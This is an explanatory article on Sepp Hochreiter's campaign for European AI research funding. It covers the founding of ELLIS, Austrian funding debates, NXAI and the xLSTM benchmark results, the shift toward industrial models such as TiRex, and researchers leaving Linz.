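# Sepp Hochreiter on European AI Sovereignty, Research Funding and Brain Drain

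## 2018 to 2023: the founding of ELLIS and the request for public money

Sepp Hochreiter is a German computer scientist who heads the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, Austria. He is best known for co-inventing Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a neural network that Google, Apple and Amazon built into products with billions of users. He has argued publicly for years that Europe does much of the basic research in artificial intelligence while companies elsewhere get the researchers and the revenue. His argument is part of a wider debate about AI sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to build, run and control the AI it relies on without depending on foreign suppliers. It also concerns brain drain, the loss of trained researchers to other countries or from universities to companies.

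### LSTM and the laboratory in Linz

In his 1991 diploma thesis, Hochreiter studied why deep neural networks, those with many layers, fail to learn. A network learns by comparing its output with the right answer and sending the error backwards through its layers or, if it reads a sequence, through the steps of the sequence. Each step multiplies the error signal by some factor. With a typical factor of 0.9, less than 0.003 per cent of the signal remains after 100 steps, and the network cannot learn that something at the start of a sentence mattered for its end. This loss of signal is called the vanishing gradient problem. Hochreiter's biography at IEEE CAS, an engineering society, credits him with discovering it and traces LSTM to the same thesis, although the paper with Jürgen Schmidhuber that made LSTM known came out only in 1997.

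LSTM adds a memory cell that carries information from step to step almost unchanged, so the error signal can travel back many steps without fading. Gates, trained with the rest of the network, control what enters the cell, what stays in it and what it passes on. The network can then retain, for example, the subject of a long sentence until it reaches the verb.

By 2017, Google used LSTM networks in its speech recognition for Android, its voicemail and its translation service, and Apple used them for word suggestions on the iPhone keyboard, according to Land Oberösterreich's press paper *Prof. Sepp Hochreiter entscheidet sich für Zukunft an der JKU* (2017). In it, Hochreiter remarked that LSTM networks were in practically every mobile phone, which was a fair description at the time. The transformer, a network design that compares every part of a text with every other part, has since replaced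 them in most language work.

The press paper was issued because Hochreiter had decided to stay at JKU. Several universities, including Marburg, had been trying to recruit him, and JKU and the provincial government responded with a new laboratory, the LIT AI Lab, which he was to build and lead. Michael Strugl, then deputy governor, made the lab the core of the province's AI strategy. The pattern of the following years was already present in August 2017, with offers coming from abroad and a public body having to give a well-known researcher a reason to turn them down.

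### The open letter of April 2018

On 24 April 2018, a group of European machine learning researchers published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, or ELLIS. ELLIS (2018) now introduces the letter as a plan to secure Europe's sovereignty and competitiveness in modern AI. The signatories wrote of competitiveness and did not use the word "sovereignty", but part of their reasoning concerned foreign control.

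The signatories believed that machine learning was driving a technological and social revolution with large consequences for Europe's economy, and that Europe was not keeping up. North America had many of the best laboratories and the best places to take a doctorate, and both North America and China were investing far more. Much basic research had moved into industry, which offered higher salaries, substantial freedom and a fast route to the market, and universities everywhere were struggling to keep their best scientists. The United States loses little when a professor in California joins a nearby company, but a professor in Europe who moves to industry tends to end up with a foreign employer, because most companies that do top research in the field are under American or Chinese control. According to the signatories, American firms were continuously trying to recruit virtually all of the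 leading people at Europe's few strong sites.

The signatories wrote that "there is no shortage of funding for AI research," which seems at odds with Hochreiter's later complaints. They saw the difficulty as attracting outstanding people. They argued that the quality of individual researchers determines a laboratory's strength, and that only the very best draw in others. Europe had few posts that could tempt such people, for example a directorship at a Max Planck institute in Germany or a full professorship at ETH Zurich.

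The signatories proposed an intergovernmental organisation modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, with sites at the strongest universities of the partner countries. ELLIS would employ researchers permanently, offer them a career path from the equivalent of assistant professor to full professor, and let them divide their time between ELLIS and a university or company. It would also run a European doctoral programme and publish openly. Researchers could found companies on their own inventions. ELLIS would hold a modest share and make no further claims as long as the company was set up in a partner country. Each site was to be at least as large as a major Max Planck institute, which they estimated would require about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million within ten years. They wanted to start in 2018 because they considered existing funding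 structures too slow.

Money mattered as a means of creating posts that top researchers would accept. The signatories also conceded that the foreign companies brought benefits as well as draining talent. American laboratories in Europe made their host cities more attractive to students and trained professionals, some of whom went on to found start-ups. Driving those laboratories out would have hurt the local research communities that the letter was meant to protect.

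On 18 June 2018, within eight weeks of the ELLIS letter, researchers from the wider AI community published a rival open letter for an initiative called CLAIRE, now renamed CAIRNE. They called for a decisive investment across all areas of artificial intelligence, including those that do not rely on learning from data. They also wanted a network of laboratories around a new central facility, which would provide infrastructure but have no permanent scientific staff. Spreading money over the whole field would dilute it if machine learning is the main source of progress, but a laboratory for machine learning alone would be too narrow if useful systems also need logic, planning and explicit knowledge. ELLIS kept its focus on machine learning, arguing that learning-based methods also offered the best chance of approaching human-level intelligence, and the two groups agreed to endorse each other's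 proposals. Developments since 2018 have favoured ELLIS's view of where the large advances would come from, but they do not settle whether Europe was wise to run two campaigns for the same governments' attention.

### What ELLIS became

The letter presents a group's arguments, but Hochreiter made a statement of his own when the founding of ELLIS was announced on 6 December 2018. ELLIS (2018) named him, along with Schmidhuber, Bernhard Schölkopf, Max Welling and others, among the researchers who had set up a society to build the laboratory. They made the announcement at the field's main conference, held that year in Montreal. Hochreiter wrote that the European academic environment had made it possible to discover the vanishing gradient and LSTM, and that this "European invention" now worked in most speech and text systems of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. He hoped ELLIS would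 help European companies use such results. All five companies he named are American, so his statement already contains part of the later complaint.

Amazon, Facebook and Google were also among the project's declared supporters, along with Audi, Bosch, Siemens and other European firms. The companies gain from a larger supply of trained researchers and from open publication, and the founders gained prominent endorsements. The American companies' support was not improper, but it means ELLIS was never set up as a barrier between European laboratories and American employers.

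The first 17 ELLIS units followed in December 2019, in ten European countries and Israel. According to the news lines on ELLIS's *Unit Linz* page, the initiative had mobilised more than €200 million for the next five years, and the network had 30 units by September 2020. The sum is small compared with what the letter requested. Spread evenly, €200 million gives each of the first 17 units about €2.4 million a year, while the signatories wanted annual budgets that would grow to €30 million. At the letter's figure of €100 million a site, infrastructure alone would have cost €1.7 billion for 17 sites. The comparison is rough because the letter did not fix the number of sites and allowed for a gradual build-up, but the gap is too large for these details to explain.

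ELLIS also differs in form from what the letter proposed. It describes itself as a network of excellence that connects researchers across borders, and its members in Linz work at their university, the unit's only participating institution. The fellowships and joint doctoral programme proposed in the letter exist, and these were the parts that a grassroots initiative could start by itself. An intergovernmental employer with its own buildings, permanent posts and "top packages" needed treaties and budgets that only governments could supply.

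Linz was one of the 17. According to a July 2026 profile by the unit's own coordinator, it has 12 members (three fellows, two scholars and seven others) and roughly 30 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers (ELLIS, 2026). The unit grew out of the LIT AI Lab, which began with three groups: Hochreiter's on deep learning, Armin Biere's on logical reasoning and Gerhard Widmer's on computational perception. Its doctoral students have co-supervisors in Oxford, London and Alicante. The profile covers work on drug discovery, software for analysing music, and sequence models. The sequence models include xLSTM, an extended LSTM that Hochreiter's group developed as an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation. The profile also lists prizes and two spin-off companies, NXAI and Emmi AI. A profile written by the unit's coordinator is unlikely to dwell on failures, but it describes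 a productive research group, though one considerably smaller than the major Max Planck institute of the 2018 plan.

### Research in Europe, revenue elsewhere

In JKU's *AI-Pioneer Prof. Hochreiter Presented with the "Neural Networks Pioneer Award"*, a university interviewer asked Hochreiter whether ELLIS had helped Europe to catch up. He answered that Europe was behind in application, not in research, because the Americans and Chinese turned results into products faster. He illustrated the problem with a technology developed in Linz that had "just been sold to Amazon". He also saw signs of improvement, including more start-ups and more open-minded companies such as Audi.

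Hochreiter's second story about Amazon concerns self-normalizing networks, which he worked on at JKU. They keep the signals inside a deep network within a stable range from layer to layer, so that training does not break down. In *Das europäische KI-Paradox*, an article in the Upper Austrian magazine Die Macher, he recounts that Amazon, rather than a European company, was the first to take up the method, using it for ratings and targeted advertising. He says that Amazon made an extra billion euros in revenue within a very short time, and that somebody bought him a mojito at a conference in thanks.

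Hochreiter is the only source for the anecdote. The article contains no confirmation from Amazon and no explanation of how anyone could separate the effect of one method from the other influences on such a large company's sales, so the billion is best taken as an illustration. It is also unclear how the story relates to the technology that Linz "sold", because Hochreiter did not name that technology in the university interview. If it was the same one, someone in Linz received more for it than the drink in the anecdote.

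The broader claim has better support, since nobody disputes that American companies use LSTM. But the reason for it is still open. Die Macher also quotes Markus Manz, who runs a software research centre in Hagenberg near Linz. Manz thinks European researchers solve the technical problem, publish, perhaps build a prototype, and then stop because hardly anyone has thought about the market. He wants scouts to search laboratories for results that companies can use, and he cites ETH Zurich, whose holdings in young companies are worth billions. Michael Haslgrübler of the research centre Pro²Future blames a lack of appetite for risk. He says investors put billions into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, without knowing whether they would get any of it back.

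On this reading, more money for basic research would not by itself help, and could even widen the gap, because Europe would publish more results for others to exploit. The ELLIS rules addressed this only by encouraging researchers to found start-ups in Europe. Open publication leaves any company in the world free to use a method, and Amazon did not need a European start-up to do so. Some European firms did work with Linz. By 2017 Audi was running a joint deep learning centre with JKU, and the online retailer Zalando was paying for a project that used LSTM to spot fashion trends, as Land Oberösterreich reported at the time. Amazon and Google differed in that they could bring a method to a very large number of customers at once.

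### The request for money and the answers to it

Hochreiter's best-known demand was for €60 million to €100 million for more staff and compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that AI models need) at the institute in Linz. The figure comes from *KI-Professor Hochreiter* (Ertl, 2026), an interview in the Austrian newspaper *Kurier*. In it, Josef Ertl reminded Hochreiter that he had asked for this sum in one of their earlier conversations and had not received it. Ertl did not give a date or say which minister or office the request was meant for. Hochreiter did not dispute the account and replied that it had led to the founding of the company NXAI, which places the request before December 2023. The amount is close to what the ELLIS signatories had in mind for one site's infrastructure. In effect, Hochreiter was asking Austria to pay for the laboratory that the ELLIS letter had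 proposed but the network had not delivered.

In the summer of 2022 Hochreiter gave *Der Standard* an interview about a new digital university that the federal government planned for Linz. The headline was "Es ist zum Weinen" ("It is enough to make you weep"). On 6 July Helmut Brandstätter, a member of the liberal opposition party NEOS, raised the matter in the Nationalrat, the lower house of parliament. According to Brandstätter's (2022) account of the interview, the plans left out computer science and AI, and the premiers of two German states, the chancellery in Berlin and the Hasso Plattner foundation had been urging Hochreiter to return to Germany. Brandstätter said he had asked the science minister, Martin Polaschek, whether anyone in the ministry had telephoned Hochreiter. He reported that no one had, and that the minister did not know who Hochreiter was.

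Polaschek was not in the chamber to give his own version. Peter Weidinger, of the governing People's Party, replied half an hour later. Weidinger (2022) said that Hochreiter had a firm place in Austrian science and that the ministry was in close talks with JKU about the new university. He said Hochreiter had also applied to the federal excellence programme, which might be a way to keep such researchers in the country. He added that Austria spent 3.26 per cent of its economic output on research and development, the third-highest share in the European Union. That figure is a reasonable reply to the charge that Austria neglects research, but it does not show how much of the money reached AI.

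The share for AI appears to have been small. In 2021 the federal government announced €7 million for a programme called "Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030". In a July 2023 debate, a Social Democrat called the sum derisory and said that excellent researchers were leaving for lack of infrastructure (Nationalrat, 2023). That October, Kucharowits and Kuntzl (2023), two members of the same party, proposed more state funding for basic AI research in *Bereitstellung von höheren finanziellen Mitteln für die KI-Grundlagenforschung*. They cited Günter Klambauer, a colleague of Hochreiter's in Linz, who had said that only developing countries invested so little, and they likened the €7 million to what Uganda and Mexico spend. This was opposition rhetoric, and the €7 million was for one programme, not all of Austria's spending on AI. Even so, the most that Hochreiter had requested for one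 institute was about 14 times that amount.

Upper Austria gave more, but to JKU as a whole rather than to Hochreiter in particular. In September 2022 the province promised the university an additional €25 million for 2023 to 2025, a little over €8 million a year, according to Land Oberösterreich's *Kräftiger Schub für Spitzenforschung in Oberösterreich* (2022).

At a press conference of the Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence on 14 June 2023, Hochreiter said that Austria played in the Champions League in expertise but in the "District League" in money. VCLA's *State of AI in Austria* (2023), an account by a Viennese centre for logic and algorithms, also reports him saying that he had developed a rival to ChatGPT that he thought superior, that Austria could not provide the resources to test it further, and that he might have to accept an offer from Germany or Saudi Arabia. Asked how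 much money was needed, he named €500 million as the bare minimum, all of it for basic research in AI. This figure was for the country and was distinct from the request for the institute.

Other speakers at the press conference described the same shortage. Thomas Eiter of TU Wien said that many students left Austria after graduating because they saw few prospects there. Robert Legenstein of TU Graz had met job applicants who complained about the local computing capacity. Bernhard Nessler, from the Hagenberg centre, said that a strategy paper for basic AI research, sent to the ministry four years earlier, had received little response. Axel Polleres of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, however, knew of scientists who had gone to Amazon or Google and were now willing to return, because of layoffs or for personal reasons.

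No politician seems to have refused Hochreiter directly. He told the press conference that he had spoken with the president of the Nationalrat and the state secretary for digitisation, Florian Tursky, and that both were willing in general to support his efforts but had to wait for the budget negotiations. In a written answer that year (Nationalrat, 2023), the government promised to strengthen AI within its existing funding programmes and to examine whether AI should have its own programme. When the budget reached parliament in November, Brandstätter (2023) complained that basic research was still short of money. He had visited Hochreiter with Tursky and believed that with more funding Hochreiter could have built something like a European ChatGPT, to which Rudolf Taschner of the People's Party interjected that this would cost a bit.

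The largest sum came through the excellence programme that Weidinger had pointed to. The Austrian Science Fund chose "Bilateral AI", a research cluster led by Hochreiter, and JKU announced funding of up to €70 million in its *Bilateral AI*. The terms were quite different from those of the request, although the headline figure was similar. The first phase brings €33 million over five years, of which the participating institutions have to provide 40 per cent, according to *Forscher arbeiten an KI mit mehr Weltverständnis* by the South Tyrolean news site STOL. This leaves about €20 million from the fund, or €4 million a year, for research groups at several institutions. The cluster combines machine learning with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. That is close to the breadth the CLAIRE group had argued for in 2018, and quite different from a large computer in Linz for training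 language models.

Computing power came later and was also shared. JKU announced that the supercomputer MUSICA would start operating in Linz, Vienna and Innsbruck in 2025, at a total cost of €36 million. A speaker in the Nationalrat (2025) promised €40 million from the European Union and another €40 million from Austria for the AI Factory Austria at TU Wien, with start-ups and smaller companies as the main beneficiaries. Upper Austria has also turned towards industry, and is backing a centre for physical and industrial AI on the Linz campus together with five local companies, according to Tips' *EU-weit erstes Exzellenzzentrum für physische und industrielle Künstliche Intelligenz an Linzer Universität*. About €4 million is going to research projects in companies, according to Tips' *„WunderKInd OÖ“-Offensive*.

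Together these sums exceed what Hochreiter had wanted for the institute, so it is hard to claim that Austria did nothing. The argument for spending the money this way is that competitive grants and shared machines serve many groups, and a government that gave €100 million to one professor would have had to justify it to all the others. The argument against is that training a large model takes a great deal of compute in one place, under one team's control, for months, and a third of a shared supercomputer is a poor substitute for that. When Ertl asked in August 2026 what the institute in Linz still lacked, Hochreiter again named computing capacity and salaries high enough to stop other employers from hiring its staff away.

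## December 2023 to 2025: NXAI and the plan for a European language model

While Austrian ministries were putting off Hochreiter's request for public money, he was already promoting xLSTM, the technology he wanted to spend it on. In 2023 he told Analytics India Magazine, a technology news site, that xLSTM, which his group had not yet published, was far better than GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, and that he wanted to "kick OpenAI from the supermarket". He also admitted that he had worked only with small datasets and could not be sure the advantage would hold on larger ones. He was keeping xLSTM secret because he had published its predecessor, LSTM, and "didn't get one cent", and because he thought secrecy might help keep the new technology in Europe.

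The university was less careful. On 29 September 2023 JKU (2023) announced that Hochreiter had won the innovation category of the German AI Prize, worth €35,000, and added that his language model had beaten GPT-4 in preliminary tests. The press release gave no test, score or model size. If a small model predicts text better than another small model trained on the same data, that is promising, but it is little evidence of how the model would compare with GPT-4, a very large commercial system.

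Hochreiter was looking for private money at the same time. In the summer of 2023 he presented xLSTM to 25 industry representatives at a hotel in Zug am Arlberg and asked for more than €100 million. *Millions for XLSTM* (2024), an article by Hannover Messe, the trade fair that co-hosted the meeting, reports that the guests were impressed but none of them wanted to write a blank cheque. In November 7Lytix, an AI start-up in Linz, began a funding round and promised part of the proceeds to Hochreiter's institute. 7Lytix had raised only €3 million so far and was unlikely to supply the sums he had in mind, but he welcomed the offer. In brutkasten's *7Lytix startet Kooperation mit KI-Guru Sepp Hochreiter und sucht Investoren* (2023), he warned that Austria urgently needed more investment to keep top AI research in the country, and said his group was training models that would soon challenge ChatGPT.

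### The founding of NXAI

The money came from the industrialist Stefan Pierer, whose group owned the motorcycle maker KTM. His representative had attended the meeting at the hotel. In December 2023 Pierer's digital holding company founded NXAI in Linz with Hochreiter and Netural X, an Austrian firm that builds start-ups. Pierer Digital Holding and Netural X each took 37 per cent of the shares and Hochreiter took 26 per cent, according to bpv Hügel, the law firm that advised him.

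The founders promised a European large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. JKU's launch announcement, *AI Made in Europe*, described xLSTM as faster and more accurate than all previous language models, although no paper on it was publicly available yet. Hochreiter said NXAI would provide start-up funding for the computing capacity he needed to scale up xLSTM. The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* ran the headline "Sepp versus Sam", referring to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

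Hochreiter's shareholding in NXAI is relevant to everything he has said about AI policy since. Until December 2023 he was asking for money for a public university. From then on, more public spending on European AI, or a preference among European companies for local suppliers, could also raise the value of a firm he partly owned. He had been making the same argument for years before NXAI existed, and his financial interest does not make it wrong. That interest can also conflict with European sovereignty. The introduction to *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, an August 2026 interview by Judex (2026), mentions the dilemma he would face if American investors one day offered a lot of money for his inventions.

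Hannover Messe wrote only that Pierer had invested "many millions". The best available figure is in VCBacked's *NXAI*, an entry in a commercial funding database, which lists a total of $22.9 million raised (about €21 million at the time), with Stefan Pierer as the named investor. The figure is approximate because such databases can miss private transactions. It is between a fifth and a third of what Hochreiter had requested from Austria for the institute.

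By February 2024, more than 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, were working on xLSTM around the world. Albert Ortig, who runs both NXAI and Netural, expected to finish tests on small and medium datasets by the end of March and start on large ones in June, according to notes for the Industrial AI Podcast on fyyd. Hannover Messe's *XLSTM* (2024) reported that the team wanted to beat all known models in every category, and pointed out that Pierer had taken a risk on a company without a product.

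A few months after the launch, NXAI announced that it wanted to raise $100 million before the end of 2024, according to brutkasten's *Hochreiter-Startup NXAI*. By November the target was €100 million by the beginning of 2025. Ortig, interviewed for Invest in Austria's *NXAI* (2024), was confident but called raising the money a big challenge and wished investors would take more risks. There is no sign that the round closed. VCBacked dates NXAI's most recent funding to December 2023, and in August 2026 Hochreiter still told Ertl that larger start-ups lacked capital.

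The timing was also unlucky, because on 25 November 2024, less than two weeks after Ortig's interview appeared, Pierer Industrie (2024) announced that it was starting restructuring proceedings. A day later, KTM's parent company, PIERER Mobility, said in *KTM AG takes a pit stop for the future* (2024) that KTM would apply for court-supervised restructuring because it could not secure interim financing in time. Two of the group's digital businesses, Avocodo and Pierer E-Commerce, then also became insolvent. Avocodo had earned more than 80 per cent of its revenue from KTM companies, according to VOL.AT's *KTM-Bankruptcy Affects More Companies*.

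NXAI survived the crisis. It released its largest language model in the following months and was still presenting new products in 2026. The crisis probably made it harder to raise capital, since a backer negotiating with its own creditors is poorly placed to lead a €100 million round, but there is no direct evidence that Pierer promised money and then withheld it. The group has since recovered somewhat. Pierer Industrie said in its *Public disclosure of inside information according to article 17 MAR* (2026) that it would repay €247.5 million of bonds and loans ahead of schedule.

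### Why computing cost matters for sovereignty

The case for a European language model depended on cost. Europe had fewer large data centres and less capital than the United States, so a European company that copied the transformer would have to compete on spending. A design that produced equally good models with less compute would reduce that disadvantage.

Transformers use an operation called attention to compare the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text with one another. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as much computation for attention. xLSTM reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size memory at each token, so a text ten times as long needs ten times as much computation.

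The contrast applies only to the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Both designs also contain large layers that process each token separately, and the computation in those layers grows in proportion to the length of the text. With short texts, these layers account for most of the computation, so the two designs need about the same amount. xLSTM has an advantage with long documents, long chains of reasoning, and devices with little memory, because a transformer has to store data for every earlier token, while xLSTM's memory does not grow.

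The original LSTM had the same low computing requirements but lost to the transformer because of three limitations, which Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) tried to remove in *xLSTM*. It had trouble replacing a stored value when a better candidate came along. It compressed information into memory cells that each held a single number. It also had to process text one step at a time during training, which wastes chips built to do many calculations at once.

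xLSTM deals with the first problem by changing the gates. In the old network a gate could only take values between 0 and 1. An exponential gate can take much larger values, so a new item can outweigh everything already in memory. For the second problem, a variant called mLSTM replaces the single number with a table of numbers, or matrix, which it updates by the rule

C_t = f_t · C_(t−1) + i_t · v_t k_tᵀ

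Here C is the memory, v_t is the content stored at step t, and k_t is the key for finding it later. The forget gate f_t controls how much of the old memory the network keeps, and the input gate i_t controls how strongly it writes the new entry. The network later retrieves the content by multiplying the memory by a query that resembles the key.

mLSTM also solves the third problem, because its gates do not depend on the network's output at the previous step and training can process many positions in parallel. This has a price. A second variant, sLSTM, keeps the dependence on the previous step, and it can follow a changing state in a way that mLSTM cannot. One test asked models to work out whether a sequence contained an even or odd number of a certain symbol, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect result. A network made only of sLSTM scored 1.0, one made only of mLSTM scored 0.04,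 and Llama, a transformer design from Meta, scored 0.03.

### What the tests found

The paper appeared in May 2024 and gave outsiders their first chance to check the previous year's claims. Pöppel and colleagues first trained xLSTM and 12 other designs, each with roughly 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 15 billion tokens of text. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token. xLSTM reached 13.43, against 14.25 for Llama and 13.70 for Mamba, a rival design whose computation also grows in proportion to the length of the text. The "GPT-3" in the comparison was a small network built to GPT-3's design, not OpenAI's product.

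In the second round, the team trained models of four sizes on 300 billion tokens and compared xLSTM with one design from each rival family. They chose RWKV-4 to represent the other recurrent networks, which read text step by step. Newer versions of RWKV had scored better in the first round, but the team found workable training settings for them only after the second round had begun. The table below shows the results for the largest size, nominally 1.3 billion parameters. Its last column gives the average accuracy on six sets of questions that test reading and common sense.

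| Design | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| xLSTM (mLSTM only) | 8.89 | 58.48 |
| Mamba | 9.14 | 58.41 |
| Llama | 9.44 | 56.99 |
| RWKV-4 | 9.83 | 54.78 |

xLSTM predicted text best at all four sizes. On the questions its lead over Llama was clear, but its lead over Mamba had shrunk to 0.07 percentage points, which is too little to mean anything. The results support the claim that xLSTM was a competitive design at small scale. They do not support the university's claim about GPT-4, which the study did not test. heise online's *xLSTM*, a report in the German technology press, made the same point and noted that NXAI nevertheless expected xLSTM to become the most powerful language model in the world. Hochreiter announced on X that NXAI had started to build "our own European LLM".

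Another objection was that the tests gave every design about the same number of parameters and the same text, but not the same computing time. This was a serious omission in an argument about computing efficiency. Pöppel and colleagues acknowledged that their mLSTM code ran about four times slower than FlashAttention, the standard fast program for transformers. With equal time on the same chips, a transformer could have trained on more text and might have closed the gap.

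In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) redesigned the xLSTM network around mLSTM alone. This made training 3.5 times faster at 1.4 billion parameters, but predictions were slightly worse. They also reported new training code that ran faster than FlashAttention. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, using 128 Nvidia H100 chips. On a single chip, it generated text about 50 per cent faster than Mamba models of similar size, and it responded faster than the Llama models at every input length they tried.

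On a public set of six benchmarks, the model scored 0.260, ahead of the older Llama 2 (0.241) but behind Llama 3.1 (0.275) and far behind Qwen2.5 (0.379), a Chinese model of about the same size. In mathematics it scored 0.036 against Qwen's 0.165. Beck and colleagues placed their model in the mid-range and argued that better training data, with more mathematics and code, could bring it level with the strongest. They may be right, since several of the competitors had trained on much more text. But an efficient design does not supply good data or long training runs, which also cost money. One of the paper's eight authors had moved to Google DeepMind by the time it was published.

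*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, gave the fullest answer to the objection. It compared 292 transformers with 380 xLSTM models. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For the same number of training calculations, xLSTM made smaller prediction errors, because it uses fewer calculations to relate tokens to one another and the network can therefore be larger. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM took 30 to 50 per cent less time to begin its answer than a transformer of the same size, but with short prompts there was little difference.

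This largely settles the complaint about parameters, at least against the transformers in the study, which followed the 2023 design of Llama 2. The comparison left out mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only part of the network for each token, and hybrids that combine attention with a recurrent memory. It also measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks. In 2024, xLSTM had led clearly in prediction but only slightly in tasks. Hochreiter is an author of all three papers, and most of his co-authors worked for JKU, NXAI or both. That is normal for a new design, but independent teams have more reason to look for conditions where xLSTM loses.

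Even if the plan had succeeded completely, its benefits would not have stayed only in Europe, which is a difficulty for the sovereignty argument. In early 2024 Hochreiter was putting a product and a patent ahead of the paper so that European industry would benefit first. NXAI then published the method, and in 2025 it released the 7B model and its training code for anyone to use. An American company can save computation with xLSTM as easily as an Austrian one, much as Google and Apple benefited from LSTM. Netural (2026), summarising an April 2026 talk with Hochreiter, listed patents as one way to keep advances in Europe and described open models as indispensable for showing the world what Europe can do. NXAI needs both, but each open release gives away some of what a patent is meant to protect.

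### From a rival to ChatGPT to models for machines

NXAI was interested in industry from the start, and German manufacturers were making appointments in Linz by February 2024, but its announcements put the language model first. Over 2024 the company began to put industry first, presenting the 7B model as a tool for automation, quality control and predicting when machines need maintenance. It presented two other projects alongside the model: AI4Simulation, which replaces slow numerical simulations of things such as air flow or moving particles, and Vision-LSTM for images.

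In November 2024, Ortig was asked how a new company from Linz could compete with OpenAI or Google. He answered that NXAI was concentrating on industry, "a niche that many large AI players are unwilling or unable to serve". Manufacturers want AI that runs inside a robot, a vehicle or a conveyor belt, where memory and energy are scarce and responses must be fast. xLSTM suits those conditions. Ortig also saw industrial AI as an opportunity for Europe, but complained that people had been discussing it for years without getting started.

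Hochreiter justified the change with a historical argument. His lecture slides, *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the development of a technology into basic research, scaling up and industrialisation, with the steam engine and ammonia production as examples. On this account, the race to build ever larger language models belongs to the second phase, and Europe can still win the third. He made the same case in August 2026, in a lecture announced by Maier (2026) in *Recording available*. The argument is attractive for a region with many factories and few giant data centres. It also suits NXAI. The company's managers presented the change as a choice of market, but with about €21 million raised and the large funding round still open, they had little prospect of paying for a direct competitor to ChatGPT.

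The clearest product of the new direction is TiRex, which forecasts time series (sequences of measurements such as temperatures, sales or a motor's vibrations). It is a foundation model, meaning it was trained on broad data to serve many purposes. A customer supplies the beginning of a series and TiRex continues it without further training. Netural suggests using it to predict wear, breakdowns and stock levels, and claims that better stock forecasts alone could save warehouses several million euros a year. Netural sells such services and co-owns NXAI, so customers would need to confirm that figure.

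TiRex has 35 million parameters, one two-hundredth the size of xLSTM 7B. Many forecasting models predict one stretch of the future, treat that prediction as fact, and use it to predict the next, so early mistakes build up. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that TiRex instead treats the whole future as missing values and fills them in, which makes long forecasts more stable. The review calls TiRex the first and so far only foundation model for forecasting with a recurrent design. It uses sLSTM, the variant that can follow a changing state and that the 7B language model had given up for speed. Giving up speed to follow state is sensible when forecasting a machine whose next reading depends on what it has just been doing.

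The budget is also much smaller. *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that the successor's main training run used two H100 chips, whereas the language model had needed 128. A university institute or a medium-sized company can afford that. Hochreiter's argument that a better algorithm can make up for a lack of money is most convincing in this market, because nobody needs a billion-euro data centre to take part.

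NXAI has kept moving in this direction. It is now working with NEURA Robotics on memory for robots, according to Industriemagazin's *NEURA Robotics und NXAI*. The change has narrowed what the company can contribute to AI sovereignty. A European factory that uses TiRex depends less on foreign suppliers for its forecasts, but its office staff still need a language model from another supplier.

### Public money for a different kind of research

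Public funding arrived during these years, but for research that was largely unrelated to a European ChatGPT. Upper Austria promised to keep expanding Hochreiter's LIT AI Lab (Land Oberösterreich, 2022). The largest grant went to "Bilateral AI", the Austrian Science Fund's Cluster of Excellence.

Hochreiter's slides list 35 key researchers in the cluster, from JKU, TU Wien, TU Graz, the Vienna University of Economics and Business, the University of Klagenfurt and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Three of the leading members, Thomas Eiter, Robert Legenstein and Axel Polleres, had spoken alongside Hochreiter at the June 2023 press conference on the state of Austrian AI. Divided evenly, the first-phase budget of €33 million is about €190,000 a year for each key researcher. That pays for a few doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers per group, which helps keep young scientists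 in Austria.

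## 2026: departing staff, missing investors and the sale of Emmi AI

Hochreiter still had trouble keeping his staff despite grants for shared research, and he returned to the problem in the *Kurier* interview of 2 August 2026. By then he was part-owner of a company as well as head of an institute. Ertl asked how far Upper Austria had got with Governor Thomas Stelzer's ambition to make the province a leading region for AI. Hochreiter answered that research and teaching were good, and that the AI degree course in Linz had 3,000 students, who were learning the techniques that Google and OpenAI use. He called this a treasure that somebody also has to collect, and said the region was failing to do so because its graduates went to Meta or Google.

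He gave several reasons. Many graduates come from abroad and would like to stay, but they speak English and little German, so they find it hard to get into local firms. The region is also bad at helping them start companies. The American corporations pay very well, and NXAI could compete for staff only if it had more capital. European investors are hard to find, and American ones want the company to be in the United States. A small company cannot keep its lead without money for staff and computers.

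Capital does not explain all of this. A larger budget for NXAI would not help a graduate who cannot follow a meeting in German at a local machine builder, but a language course or an English-speaking team might. The figure of 3,000 counts enrolled students, and Hochreiter did not say how many graduate each year or how many of those graduates leave. Meta and Google are unlikely to hire more than a small share of such a large course. If their recruiting hurts Linz, it is probably because they take the strongest graduates.

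### Who leaves, and what Europe loses

People use "brain drain" to describe researchers leaving Europe, researchers leaving universities for companies, and foreign companies buying researchers' employers, even when the researchers stay in their jobs. Higher university salaries might slow the move to companies, but they would not stop a takeover.

Hochreiter offers little evidence of emigration from Europe. He told Ertl that one of his employees had gone to Meta, one to Amazon and others to Google, but not where the jobs were. All three companies employ researchers in Europe, so someone who leaves Linz for Google may end up in Zurich, which is a loss for Linz but not for Europe as a whole.

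People have also moved the other way. In July, SPRIND (2026), Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten European teams for a competition to build new AI laboratories. Their founders include people who had worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face, though some may already have been in Europe, since DeepMind has its headquarters in London. NXAI hired three well-known researchers in 2024. When Invest in Austria asked Albert Ortig how he had persuaded them to come to Linz, he said that "the best researchers attract the best employees", which was also the reasoning of the ELLIS letter. Like Hochreiter's examples, these are individual cases, so they show that people move both ways but not whether Linz or Europe gains more than it loses.

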